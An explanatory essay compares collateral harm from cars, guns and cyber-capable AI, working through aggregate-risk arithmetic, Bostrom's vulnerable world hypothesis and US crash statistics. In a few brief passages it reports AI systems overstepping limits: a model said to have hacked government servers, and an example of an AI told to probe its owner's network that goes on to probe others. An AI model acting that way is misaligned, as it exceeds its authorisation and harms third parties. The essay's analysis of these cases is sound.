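# Collateral harm from powerful technologies that everyone can own: cars, guns and cyber-capable AI

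## The argument and the terms it uses

Collateral harm is harm that a technology's use causes to people other than the user, whether through accident or misuse. Examples include a pedestrian hit by a car and a bystander hit by a stray bullet. Wide distribution means that almost any adult can get and use a technology without individual approval. Any one car or gun will probably never hurt anybody, but wide distribution puts so many into use that some hurt people every day. Since 2023, several writers have argued over whether the same will be true of cyber-capable AI, AI systems that can find software flaws and exploit or repair them with little human help.

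Such systems already exist. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a model built by the AI company Anthropic by spring 2026 found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic decided that a public release would do too much harm. The security writer Bruce Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that computers have separated ability from skill, which for most of history were the same. Someone with little skill can now have a model break into a network, steal data or plant ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The need for years of training used to limit how many people could do that kind of damage.

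### Six premises

Take a "unit" to be one car, one gun, or one person's working access to a cyber-capable AI system. The argument then runs:

1. Each unit carries a small risk to people other than its user.
2. The user gains the benefit of the unit and bears only part of its cost.
3. Almost everyone gets a unit.
4. So the total harm to others is large.
5. Rules that judge units one at a time miss that total.
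6. Cyber-capable AI is like cars and guns in these respects.

If all six premises hold, wide distribution of cyber-capable AI will do a great deal of harm to people who never chose the risk, and checking one system or one customer at a time won't reveal that harm beforehand. The argument has no premise about benefits, so it can't show by itself that anyone should restrict anything. Many people, for example, know roughly how many people cars kill and still want cars.

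The argument reaches a large total mostly by multiplying the risk per unit by the number of units. This can fail in two ways. The risk per unit may be so small that even a billion units do little damage, or the units' effects may partly offset each other. If one person's gun prevents harm that another person's gun would have done, multiplying overstates the damage. Much of the dispute over AI is about this kind of offsetting.

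Premise 2 concerns who pays for the damage. The total could be large even if owners paid for all of it, but they would then have a reason to reduce it. In economics, an *external cost* is the part of an activity's cost that the person choosing the activity doesn't pay. Suppose a small shop skips a security update because installing it would take its website down for an afternoon. A criminal takes over the server and uses it to send fraudulent emails to ten thousand strangers. The strangers lose money, and the shop may never notice. Skipping the update was a sensible choice for the owner, because installing it meant losing an afternoon's sales to reduce a risk that fell mostly on other people.

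As for judging units one at a time, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi had a thought experiment that fits. Calabresi, as the fire-protection engineer Nate Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, retells it, used to offer first-year law students a gift from a malevolent god. Life would become more pleasant, and each year a thousand young people, chosen at random, would die. Nearly all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which was killing about 55,000 Americans a year when Calabresi wrote the story down in 1985. One reading is that the students had judged the whole package, whereas a car buyer only ever judges one car. Safety engineers are in the buyer's position too: they crash-test a model of car, and nobody crash-tests the decision to have so many. (Other readings are possible. The god intends the deaths, and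 drivers mostly don't.)

### Who counts as a bystander

The definition of collateral harm depends on what "user" and "harm" mean, and both need tightening before anyone can count with them.

If a driver hits a tree on an empty road and dies, the death isn't collateral harm, because the driver was the user. The term should cover only people other than the user who are directly injured or robbed through the technology's use. The driver's children lose a parent and the public pays for the ambulance, but if those losses counted, nearly every death would be collateral and the term would no longer separate users' deaths from other people's. The ambulance bill belongs under external cost, which is a broader term.

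If a drunk driver crosses the centre line and kills a sober driver, the death is collateral even though the sober driver was also using a car. "User" therefore has to mean the user of the particular unit that does the harm. This matters more as ownership spreads, because if "user" meant anyone who uses the technology, nobody would count as a bystander once everybody owned it.

Who counts as collateral also affects how to read the statistics. Wittasek puts American road deaths in 2024 at 39,254, of which 7,080, or 18 percent, were pedestrians. That figure is better read as a minimum for the collateral share, because the other 32,000 or so deaths include not only drivers who crashed alone but also people in cars that someone else hit, and passengers, who chose the trip but weren't driving.

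The definition of collateral harm excludes a gun owner's suicide, however much the gun's presence contributed to it, because the user and the victim are the same person. This doesn't imply that such deaths should matter less to policy, but it means that a total of gun deaths that includes suicides can't be used to measure collateral harm.

The user should be defined as whoever chose to own or operate the unit with some understanding of what it can do. When a four-year-old finds a parent's gun, fires it and gets hurt, the parent is the user and the child's injury is collateral. If the user were simply whoever held the gun, the injury would wrongly count as a user's accident. A teenager who dies by suicide with a parent's gun is harder to classify. No wording of the definition seems to settle that case, so a count should list such deaths separately.

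The last example is a company hacked through its supplier. Suppose a criminal uses an AI tool to break into a payroll firm and from there gets into the accounts of two hundred clients. The criminal is the user. The clients suffer collateral harm, and so does the payroll firm, even if it was the intended target. If the firm had neglected its security, it also imposed an external cost on its clients, even though it was a victim itself.

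Counting intended victims as collateral harm departs from military usage, in which collateral damage is only the harm the attacker didn't aim for. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness before Canada's parliament used the phrase in its military sense about NotPetya, a cyberattack that targeted Ukraine and then spread worldwide. The wider definition also counts the Ukrainian victims. NotPetya and WannaCry, a ransomware attack of the same year, caused billions of dollars of damage around the world in 2017, according to GZERO Media (2019). Because states carried out both, they show how far one attack can spread, but not what happens when everyone has the tools.

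AI also makes it less clear who the user is. In 2019 the computer scientist Lexing Xie compared AI with cars and wondered whether people who talk to a voice assistant are drivers or passengers. When a system works for hours by itself, the person who set the task is probably the closest thing to a driver, even if that person never saw the step that did the damage.

### Accident, misuse and the pressure to arm

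These technologies can harm other people in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing to prevent another. For example, better brakes don't stop a driver from deliberately hitting a crowd.

In an accident, the user means no harm. Xie dates the first time a car killed a pedestrian in London to 1896. The car was going four miles an hour. AI can cause accidents too. Eric Rescorla (2026) warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them. For example, a company might tell an AI system to probe the company's network for weak points, and the system might go on to probe someone else's network.

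Misuse is deliberate. In 2021 Brookings' *Cascading chaos* named drones, cyberspace and false information as the areas where AI had most potential to "democratize harm", on the grounds that AI tools require far less capital than nuclear weapons and are often sold commercially. Brian Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects AI, together with better robots and sensors, to let ever-smaller groups use targeted violence effectively and from a distance. These forecasts are about who will be able to attack, not how many people will want to.

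A break-in by an AI model can count as an accident or as misuse, depending on whether a person directed the model to the target. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece, refers to news in September that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. In such a case, investigators may find it harder to establish whether someone directed the model than to establish that the break-in happened.

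The third route is indirect, through pressure on others to arm themselves. Someone buys a gun because the neighbours have guns, or a heavier car because the other cars on the road are heavy. A hospital pays for AI defences because criminals have AI. The owners who created the pressure don't pay for these purchases, so the purchases are an external cost from the day they are made, even if nobody is ever hurt. They cause collateral harm in the strict sense only when the new gun, car or tool hurts someone. That further harm matters a lot for guns and heavy cars, but less for a purely defensive purchase, such as a tool that only repairs the hospital's own software.

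### Some security vocabulary

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow. PHP, a programming language used by many websites, had a serious one in October 2026. When a server ran out of memory, PHP could stop halfway through setting up the internal record of a visitor's request and then treat the unfinished record as valid. In the riskiest configuration, someone without a password could launch an attack before any of the website's own code ran.

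A *patch* is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and it works only where someone installs it. According to the warning that Schneier (2026) passed on, updating was the only remedy for the PHP flaws. If a server's owner was on holiday that week, the server stayed open to attack, and anyone who followed the news knew that it might be vulnerable. Security people call a flaw that the software's developers don't know about a *zero-day*, because the developers have had zero days to fix it (Schwarting, 2026). No patch exists yet, so even a diligent owner has nothing to install.

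An *open-weight model* is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, is an example. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a customer who is using it to rob banks, but nobody can take back a copy that the robber has already downloaded.

The *offence-defence balance* is how much an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance of success. Suppose a clinic spends $50,000 a year on security, and a criminal would have to spend $5,000 for an even chance of getting in, a ratio of one to ten. An AI tool then cuts the criminal's cost to $500. If the clinic changes nothing, the ratio falls to one to a hundred. If the clinic runs the same tool first and patches the flaws it finds, the criminal's cost goes back up, perhaps above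 $5,000. So we can't tell which side gains just from knowing that both have the tool. Schwarting gives the usual reason for expecting defenders to struggle, which is that attackers can try as often as they like and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attempt.

### The same objects, opposite conclusions

*The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, an April essay series by the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury (2026), makes the fullest recent comparison with cars. In the closing part, Kingsbury grants that cars are fast and convenient but asks readers to think about how they shaped cities. Cars all but removed horses and their waste from the streets. They also displaced local transit, spread cities outward, led to Black communities being bulldozed for highways, poisoned people with lead and became a leading cause of death among the young. Many parts of the United States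 now depend on cars, although a third of Americans don't drive. The resulting pressure to own a car is a milder form of the pressure to arm.

Kingsbury's list illustrates well what unit-by-unit rules miss, because a test of one car would have revealed hardly anything on it. It is weaker support for the whole argument, because some of the items, such as sprawl, aren't collateral harm in the strict sense, and Kingsbury is comparing cars with machine learning in general. Kingsbury discusses hacking in an earlier instalment on safety, also on aphyr, and argues there that language models change the cost balance for malicious attackers. Kingsbury calls the series neither balanced nor complete. Xie had drawn a more hopeful lesson from cars, arguing that people once feared them as they now fear AI, and that licences, insurance and traffic law followed.

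Guns divide people more sharply. Dylan Dean, in *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, an American Thinker essay that the site ZeroHedge reposted in September 2023, uses them to argue that AI is safer when more people have it. Dean reasons that both sides lose a nuclear exchange, so safety depends on keeping nuclear weapons with a few rational holders. Dean argues that the risk from guns, however, falls as they spread, because the best counter to a mass shooter is another armed person. In Dean's view, intelligence is like guns in that the danger comes from unequal access. American law guarantees a defendant a lawyer for this reason, Dean argues, and a second AI system could defend someone against the first as a lawyer would. Dean concludes that governments should leave open models such as Llama 2 unregulated, so that the public keeps up with large companies. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian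 Mind* also compares AI rules to gun control and rejects both.

The lawyer is the stronger part of Dean's analogy because a defence lawyer can't wound a passer-by while protecting a client, as an armed defender can. Dean also considers only deliberate attacks. Arming more people does nothing to prevent accidents, which have no attacker to deter, and may well cause more of them. The models of 2023 were also very different from the ones Schneier describes.

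David Wroe (2026), a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, uses guns as a warning in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*. He was answering *The Future is for Everyone*, in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety". In the version Open Forum published as *Balance of terror*, Wroe asks readers to imagine handing very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth in the hope that the good would outshoot the bad, and doubts that a stable balance would follow. He adds that users can strip the safeguards from any model they can download.

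Dean and Wroe agree that AI resembles a gun, but they disagree about guns. Dean thinks that armed people largely deter one another, so the total harm stays low. Wroe reads the death statistics as showing that they don't. A reader who already holds one of these views will apply it to AI, and the comparison will seem to confirm it without adding any evidence. Each premise therefore needs to be tested separately, first on cars and guns, where deaths can be counted, and then on AI, where the answers may differ. A reader could agree with Dean about guns but doubt that a hospital can deter a hacker it can't identify, or agree with Wroe about guns but be more hopeful about software, because a patch protects its owner without endangering the neighbors.

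## How small risks add up to large totals

Premise 4 was that the total harm to other people is large once almost everyone has a unit. Whether this is true depends on how harm grows with the number of users, N. It can grow in at least three ways, which call for quite different rules. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

### Adding separate risks

In the simplest case, each user's chance of hurting someone does not depend on how many other users there are. The total harm in a year is then N × p × s, where N is the number of users, p is the chance that one user harms someone that year, and s is the average size of the harm.

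Suppose a million people own a machine. Each owner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a stranger in a year, and each injury costs $50,000. Together, the owners will injure about 100 strangers a year, at a cost of $5 million. With ten million owners, the figures are 1,000 strangers and $50 million. The cost per owner is $5 a year either way, so someone who looks at owners one at a time would hardly notice it.

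### When harm takes two users

Some harm happens only when two users meet, as in a collision between two cars. N users form about N²/2 pairs, so doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Total harm then becomes aN + bN², where aN is the harm that users do on their own and bN² is the harm from meetings.

Suppose that each year there is one accident per 1,000 users acting alone, and that accidents between users grow with the square of the number of users. If 10,000 users have 10 accidents on their own and 10 with each other, the total is 20. For 20,000 users, the total is 20 plus 40, or 60. For 100,000 users, it is 100 plus 1,000, or 1,100, which is 55 times the total for a tenth as many users.

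Each newcomer also makes everyone else less safe. When one more person joins the first 10,000, collisions rise by about 0.002 a year (2bN). If both parties to a collision suffer equally, half of the added harm falls on the newcomer and half on existing users. The harm to existing users is an external cost, and it arises even if the newcomer drives perfectly well. Economists have tried to measure this cost for car crashes.

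The squared term assumes that everyone shares the same space. If a town doubles both its drivers and its roads, each driver meets about as many others as before, and collisions only double. Congestion can also make crashes milder by slowing cars down. In hacking, harm could grow with the number of attackers times the number of exposed computers, but only if each attacker has time to try them all. Automation makes that more plausible than it used to be.

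### The chance of at least one disaster

Sometimes a single event is bad enough that what matters is whether anyone causes it. If each of N users independently has a chance q of causing it, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^N, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

When q is one in a million, a thousand users produce a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. A million users produce a chance of about 63 percent, and ten million a chance above 99.99 percent. (With a million users the expected number of disasters is exactly one. The chance is below 100 percent because sometimes two or three people would act, and sometimes nobody.)

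*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) estimates how long a civilisation would last if many people could end it. If E people could do so, and each has a yearly chance P of doing it, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies this formula to the about 180,000 people who wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8 years.

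The calculation shows that a chance too small to detect in an individual can still be far too large for a population. It isn't a forecast, because nobody has measured P, and Sotos grants that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms than publish on genetic techniques.

The chance of at least one failure also depends on whether the machines fail independently. If each of a million machines has a separate one-in-a-million chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent. If they instead share a flaw, so that a single one-in-a-million event would make them all fail together, the expected number is still one, but the chance of any failure drops to one in a million.

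### What a rule has to achieve

When risks simply add up, the average risk per owner determines the total harm for a given number of owners. If half the owners in the first example had a 1 in 5,000 chance of injuring someone and the other half had none, a million owners would still injure 100 strangers. A rule that lowers the average risk by 10 percent prevents 10 percent of the injuries, even if some owners ignore it. The average also matters for collisions, where a rule may reduce crashes by a larger share than it reduces each driver's carelessness. If the chance of a crash is proportional to the product of the two drivers' carelessness, halving everyone's carelessness prevents three quarters of the collisions.

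When one disaster is enough, the most dangerous user can determine the outcome alone. If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster, the chance that it happens is 63 percent. If one person is certain to cause it and the other 999,999 never would, the average chance per person is the same, but the disaster is certain, and making the others more careful would not help. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* gives a less extreme example, in which 2,755 possible culprits each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing disaster, and median survival is 251 years. If one of them instead has a 15 percent chance per year, median survival falls to 4.2 years.

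Even when every user poses the same risk, a rule has to remove nearly all of that risk before it helps much. The table shows the effect of cutting each user's risk by the same proportion in a population of ten million users.

| Cut in each user's risk | Yearly cost of injuries (addition) | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 99.995% |
| 50% | $25 million | 99.3% |
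| 90% | $5 million | 63% |
| 99% | $500,000 | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | $50,000 | 1% |

A rule meant to prevent a single catastrophic misuse might have to work 99.9 percent of the time to be worth having, whereas speed limits and driving tests have never had to be that reliable.

By the same formula, once disaster is almost certain, extra users barely raise its probability, so a limit on access does most of its good early. Extra users do still make the disaster likely to happen sooner. By Sotos's approximation, if ten million people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster, the median time until one happened would be about 26 days.

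AI developers already face a smaller version of the problem in premise 5, where N is the number of requests to a model instead of the number of people. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of requests and then deploy them to answer billions a day. If a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer to each request, a test of 1,000 requests would probably find no dangerous answers, but a billion requests would produce about 10,000.

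Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such failures from small tests. They estimated how likely each test request was to draw out a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused, and extrapolated from the ten most dangerous requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also tried fitting a curve to all the test requests, but this underestimated the risk from the single most dangerous request 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for extrapolating from the worst ten. Typical requests were therefore a poor guide to the worst one, but a small test could still be informative if the forecast was based on its most dangerous requests.

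### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument of this kind is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, no one can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to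 be confident that it's false.

The central example is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Somebody would do it, whether from hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to such a group and can't be deterred. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that would be over 8,300 people.

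People don't have to be so extreme to misuse most harmful tools. The *malicious residual* is the small share of any large population that would use a tool to do serious harm. Its size depends on the tool. Bostrom remarks that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack maliciously, so an estimate of one in a million may be much too low for hacking.

Simple addition fits easy nukes better than the formula for the chance of at least one disaster, because each bomb ruins one city. Devastating civilisation would take hundreds of bombers, who wouldn't need to coordinate or even know of each other. The at-least-one formula fits another of Bostrom's cases, "moderately easy bio-doom", in which five semi-skilled people working for a year could release a germ that kills billions. Bostrom classes both cases as Type 1 vulnerabilities, where destruction becomes too easy for individuals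 or small groups. If the same five people could make only one small, bulky nuclear device in their year, most cities would probably survive, and the case might not qualify as Type 1.

For bio-doom, reducing the residual does nothing unless it reaches zero. Across Type 1 risks as a whole, Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. The effect is small because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need, and halving the residual helps only if that number lies between half the residual's present size and its full size. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over four powers of ten should put about 7.5 percent of it in that range.

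The person who causes the disaster may also mean well. Bostrom notes that when many people can each take some step alone, the chance that at least one of them does approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose a hundred scientists know a dangerous weapon design, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of deciding that the world would be better off if it were published. The chance that at least one publishes it is 99.4 percent.

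"Worse global warming" is a different kind of case, which Bostrom calls Type 2b. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, ordinary driving and heating could together cause devastation, though no single person did noticeable damage or wanted any. The individual harms again simply add up, although climate feedbacks could make the total rise faster. The few people who want to do harm hardly matter here, because the damage comes from ordinary people responding to ordinary incentives. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent of income might be enough to tempt half the population into such an act. But he accepts that a rule could miss a few polluters and still work.

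Bostrom's other two types depend less on how many people have the technology. In Type 2a, "safe first strike", a few powerful states have strong reasons to attack first. In Type 0, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment with a hidden danger destroys the planet even though everyone behaves responsibly.

Harm from ordinary driving has the same structure as Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, and gun murders roughly resemble his "easy nukes" scenario, since both consist of many separate attacks by unconnected people. The harm from cars and guns is far smaller, however. Bostrom defines civilisational devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. At the 2024 rate of 39,254 deaths a year, the figure Wittasek gives, American road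 deaths would take more than 30,000 years to reach 1.2 billion. Most gun harm also falls far short of the threshold. Bostrom set it high so that reaching it could plausibly justify drastic remedies, such as much heavier surveillance. Anyone who proposes those remedies for hacking has to argue that hacking could do damage on that scale, and stolen money alone would not be enough.

### Has the danger been growing?

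Many people think technology has steadily increased the harm one person can do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that one person could have harmed perhaps five people with a rock in the Stone Age, a hundred with a bomb a few centuries ago, and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. It also suggests that one person misusing a sufficiently powerful AI could harm everybody.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that smaller groups were becoming able to do more damage. He had heard people warn of this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but had yet to see a data series that showed it for any of them. He also quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders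 Sandberg, who found no strong trend in damage by small actors. Sandberg reckoned that weapons became vastly more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

Sandberg's point about teams undermines the 1945 example in particular, because no individual could have built or delivered that bomb. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, according to the physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023).

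Hanson's challenge is a good one for people who say the danger has already been rising. It is much less useful for judging Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns discoveries that nobody has made yet. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there until someone learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark. The magnesium catches fire, and the fire spreads across the surface, taking oxygen from the carbon dioxide. (Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly.) All earlier data on fire damage on that planet would have shown zero.

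Nielsen calls cheap, simple instructions that could cause a catastrophe "recipes for ruin". Nielsen proposes a rival to Bostrom's view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such recipes are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two views as ends of a continuum. Nielsen doesn't think anyone can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, partly because it covers all possible future technologies and partly because the danger of each one depends on its surroundings. Fire does less damage where there are firefighters and fire-resistant materials, and a germ does less where people are immune. So p and q depend on a tool's surroundings as well as the tool itself, and they can change while the tool stays the same.

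Hanson's other worry is that "bad cases make bad law". It may be very hard to weigh an extreme, unlikely scenario that favours more government against an equally extreme one that favours less, and he wants people to look for unfamiliar dangers of stronger governance as well as unfamiliar benefits. Bostrom acknowledges that his paper barely discusses those dangers, so the complaint is fair. But it concerns what to do about a vulnerable world and doesn't settle whether we live in one.

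### What a large total leaves out

A large total can also mislead if it isn't compared with the benefit. Suppose each owner in the first example gets $500 a year of value from the machine. A million owners gain $500 million and do $5 million of harm. With ten million owners, both figures are ten times larger, so the benefit is still 100 times the harm. When harms simply add up, the total may grow only because more people own the machine.

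With collisions, however, the total harm can exceed the total benefit. If each accident in the earlier collision example costs $50,000 and each user gains $150 a year, then 10,000 users produce $1.5 million in benefits and $1 million in harm. With 20,000 users, both are $3 million. With 30,000, the benefits are $4.5 million and the harm is $6 million. People would still be joining at 20,000, because each user gains $150 and bears only $100 in collision costs (assuming that bystanders bear the cost of the other accidents). So even if everyone wants the technology, they may not all be better off when everyone has it.

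Risk per unit can also fall faster than the number of units grows. If the number of machines rises from one million to ten million while each machine's yearly chance of injuring someone falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000, yearly injuries drop from 100 to 50. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen describes a similar pattern. Over the past four centuries, science gave individuals far more power, yet violence between people declined. A common explanation is that cooperation, empathy and institutions improved faster than the means of doing harm.

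Nielsen doesn't find this entirely reassuring and still expects that people will probably discover recipes for ruin under present institutions. The formulas suggest one reason for caution. A long decline in violence is good evidence about the average person, whose behavior determines the total when small harms add up. It is weaker evidence about the one person in ten million who matters when a single disaster is enough. In that case, q has to fall in proportion to N just to keep the chance of disaster from rising.

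The last objection is that a lack of motive may limit attacks more than a lack of means. Imagine a country of 100 million adults, of whom 1,000 would do serious harm with a hacking tool if they had one. One adult in 1,000 already has the skill to hack without it. If skill and malice are unrelated, about one person has both, and giving everyone the tool raises the number of capable attackers from one to 1,000. But if everyone who wants to attack has already learned how, there are already 1,000 capable attackers and the tool adds none. Much of the disagreement about wide distribution is about where the real world lies between these two extremes.

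Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) disagreed about how much AI would raise the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker, which the model treats as separate factors. Some said that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others wondered whether existing gangs would want to make many more attacks, since that could attract attention. But some expected newcomers to work without a gang, using old ransomware code, especially in places where the law is weak. Finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them takes up much of an attacker's time, so an existing gang with AI could attempt more attacks even without new members.

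According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. This shows that some people with a motive to attack will use AI, but not how many of them are new attackers, since gangs and state hackers were breaking into computers long before they had it.

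## Cars: harm from ordinary use

Governments have counted road deaths and registered vehicles for decades, so we can use their records to calculate how small the risk from one car is, how large the total harm is, and how much of it falls on people who weren't driving.

### The total and the risk from one vehicle

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) estimates that another 20 to 50 million people a year are injured but survive. The width of that range suggests that many countries barely count injuries.

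American records are more detailed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 39,254 deaths in 2024 (*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024*, 2026). Its later estimates are lower, at 36,640 for 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026) and 16,750 for the first half of 2026 (*Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, 2026). The calculations below use the 2024 data because they have a fuller breakdown.

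Americans had 309 million registered vehicles that year, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, or about 7,900 for each death. (The National Safety Council, which counts deaths by somewhat different criteria, puts the figure at about 7,000.) At either rate, a thousand ordinary cars would most likely go a year without a death. The average vehicle covered about 10,600 miles, and Americans drove 84 million miles for each death.

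### Which deaths are collateral

The user is the driver of the vehicle that does the harm, so passengers and people outside that vehicle are always collateral victims. In 2024, crashes killed 24,636 drivers and motorcycle riders and 6,065 passengers, according to NHTSA data. Another 8,553 people died outside any motor vehicle, including 7,080 pedestrians and 1,103 cyclists. Passengers and people outside vehicles together account for 14,618 deaths, or 37 percent of the total, about twice the share for pedestrians alone.

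Drivers are harder to classify because their deaths count as collateral harm only if someone else caused the crash. NHTSA's data separate single-vehicle crashes from crashes between vehicles, but they don't show who was at fault or how many of the dead in each type of crash were driving. The table is based on the assumption that passengers make up the same share of deaths in both types.

| Who died on US roads in 2024 | Deaths | Collateral harm? |
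|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles | 8,553 | Yes |
| Passengers | 6,065 | Yes |
| Drivers and riders in crashes with another vehicle | about 13,800 | Some of them |
| Drivers and riders in single-vehicle crashes | about 10,800 | No |

Counting every driver in the third row of the table as a collateral death would put the collateral share at 72 percent, which is too high because some of those drivers caused the crash that killed them. Counting half of them gives 55 percent. Depending on how many are counted, the yearly chance that a vehicle kills someone other than its user is between 1 in 21,000 and 1 in 11,000. Even at the higher rate, more than 99 percent of people who kept a car on the road for fifty years would never kill anyone else.

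The collateral share may well be higher worldwide, since more than half of the people who die on the roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. But motorcyclists make up nearly a third of all road deaths, according to the WHO, and some of them crash with no one else involved.

### Pollution

Cars also kill people who are not involved in crashes. *Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature on damage from cars and from the roads, parking and resource extraction that go with them, and groups the damage into violence, ill health, social injustice and environmental damage. It estimates that cars have killed 60 to 80 million people and injured at least 2 billion since their invention, and that they now cause 1 in 34 deaths.

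About 60 million people die each year, so 1 in 34 is roughly 1.8 million. Crashes account for about 1.2 million of those deaths, and most of the other 600,000 or so are presumably from air pollution. *A Global Snapshot of the Air Pollution-Related Health Impacts of Transportation Sector Emissions* (Anenberg et al., 2019) attributed only 385,000 deaths in 2015 to exhaust, although it modelled all transport, including ships and farm machinery. Exhaust models leave out dust from tyres and brakes, which may explain some of the gap.

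These totals are much less certain than the crash counts. Death certificates don't attribute deaths to a particular vehicle's exhaust, so every pollution figure depends on a model of how far a given dose of dirty air shortens life, and a review that combines several such figures depends on all their assumptions. The totals in *Car harm* also include drivers who killed only themselves, so they measure all harm, not just collateral harm. As a review of harms, *Car harm* doesn't compare them with the benefits of driving.

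Pollution fits the six-premise argument better than crashes do. Nearly everyone who breathes a car's exhaust is someone other than its driver, and the driver pays them nothing. The amount from one car is too small to matter to anyone. Regulators have also had more success with pollution than with crashes, with the major exception of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that a new car emits about 99 percent less of the common pollutants than a 1960s car did. Rules on manufacturers forced the change, and drivers didn't have to do anything.

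### What one more driver costs everyone else

The formula for harm that takes two users implies that even an additional driver who is never at fault adds to other people's risk. Suppose a careless driver runs a red light and hits a careful one. The careless driver's insurer pays, but if the careful driver had stayed at home, the junction might have been empty and the insurer would have had nothing to pay.

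In *The Accident Externality from Driving* (2005, final version 2006), Edlin and Karaca-Mandic tried to estimate, in dollars, the accident harm that drivers impose on others. They used state averages of insurance premiums and insurer payouts from 1987 to 1995. Insurance costs suited this purpose because, as they explain in a passage quoted by Econlib, the costs are in dollars and reflect both how often people crash and how badly. They followed the same states over time to see whether costs per insured car rose with traffic density, which is the number of miles driven per mile of road lane. Following the same states removes lasting differences between them, such as generous juries.

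To get from there to the cost of one driver, they had to multiply a very small number by a very large one. If one more driver raises everyone else's yearly costs by a hundredth of a cent, too little for anyone to notice on a bill, and there are 20 million other drivers, the new driver costs them $2,000 a year in total.

For California, Edlin and Karaca-Mandic estimated that a typical additional driver raised other people's insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year, depending on the statistical model. In states with little traffic, the cost per driver appeared "quite small", as the formula predicts, because there are fewer other cars to collide with. Nationally, they put the unpaid cost of accidents at about $220 billion a year. The American Prospect compared this with estimates of $78 billion for congestion and $20 billion for carbon emissions from driving.

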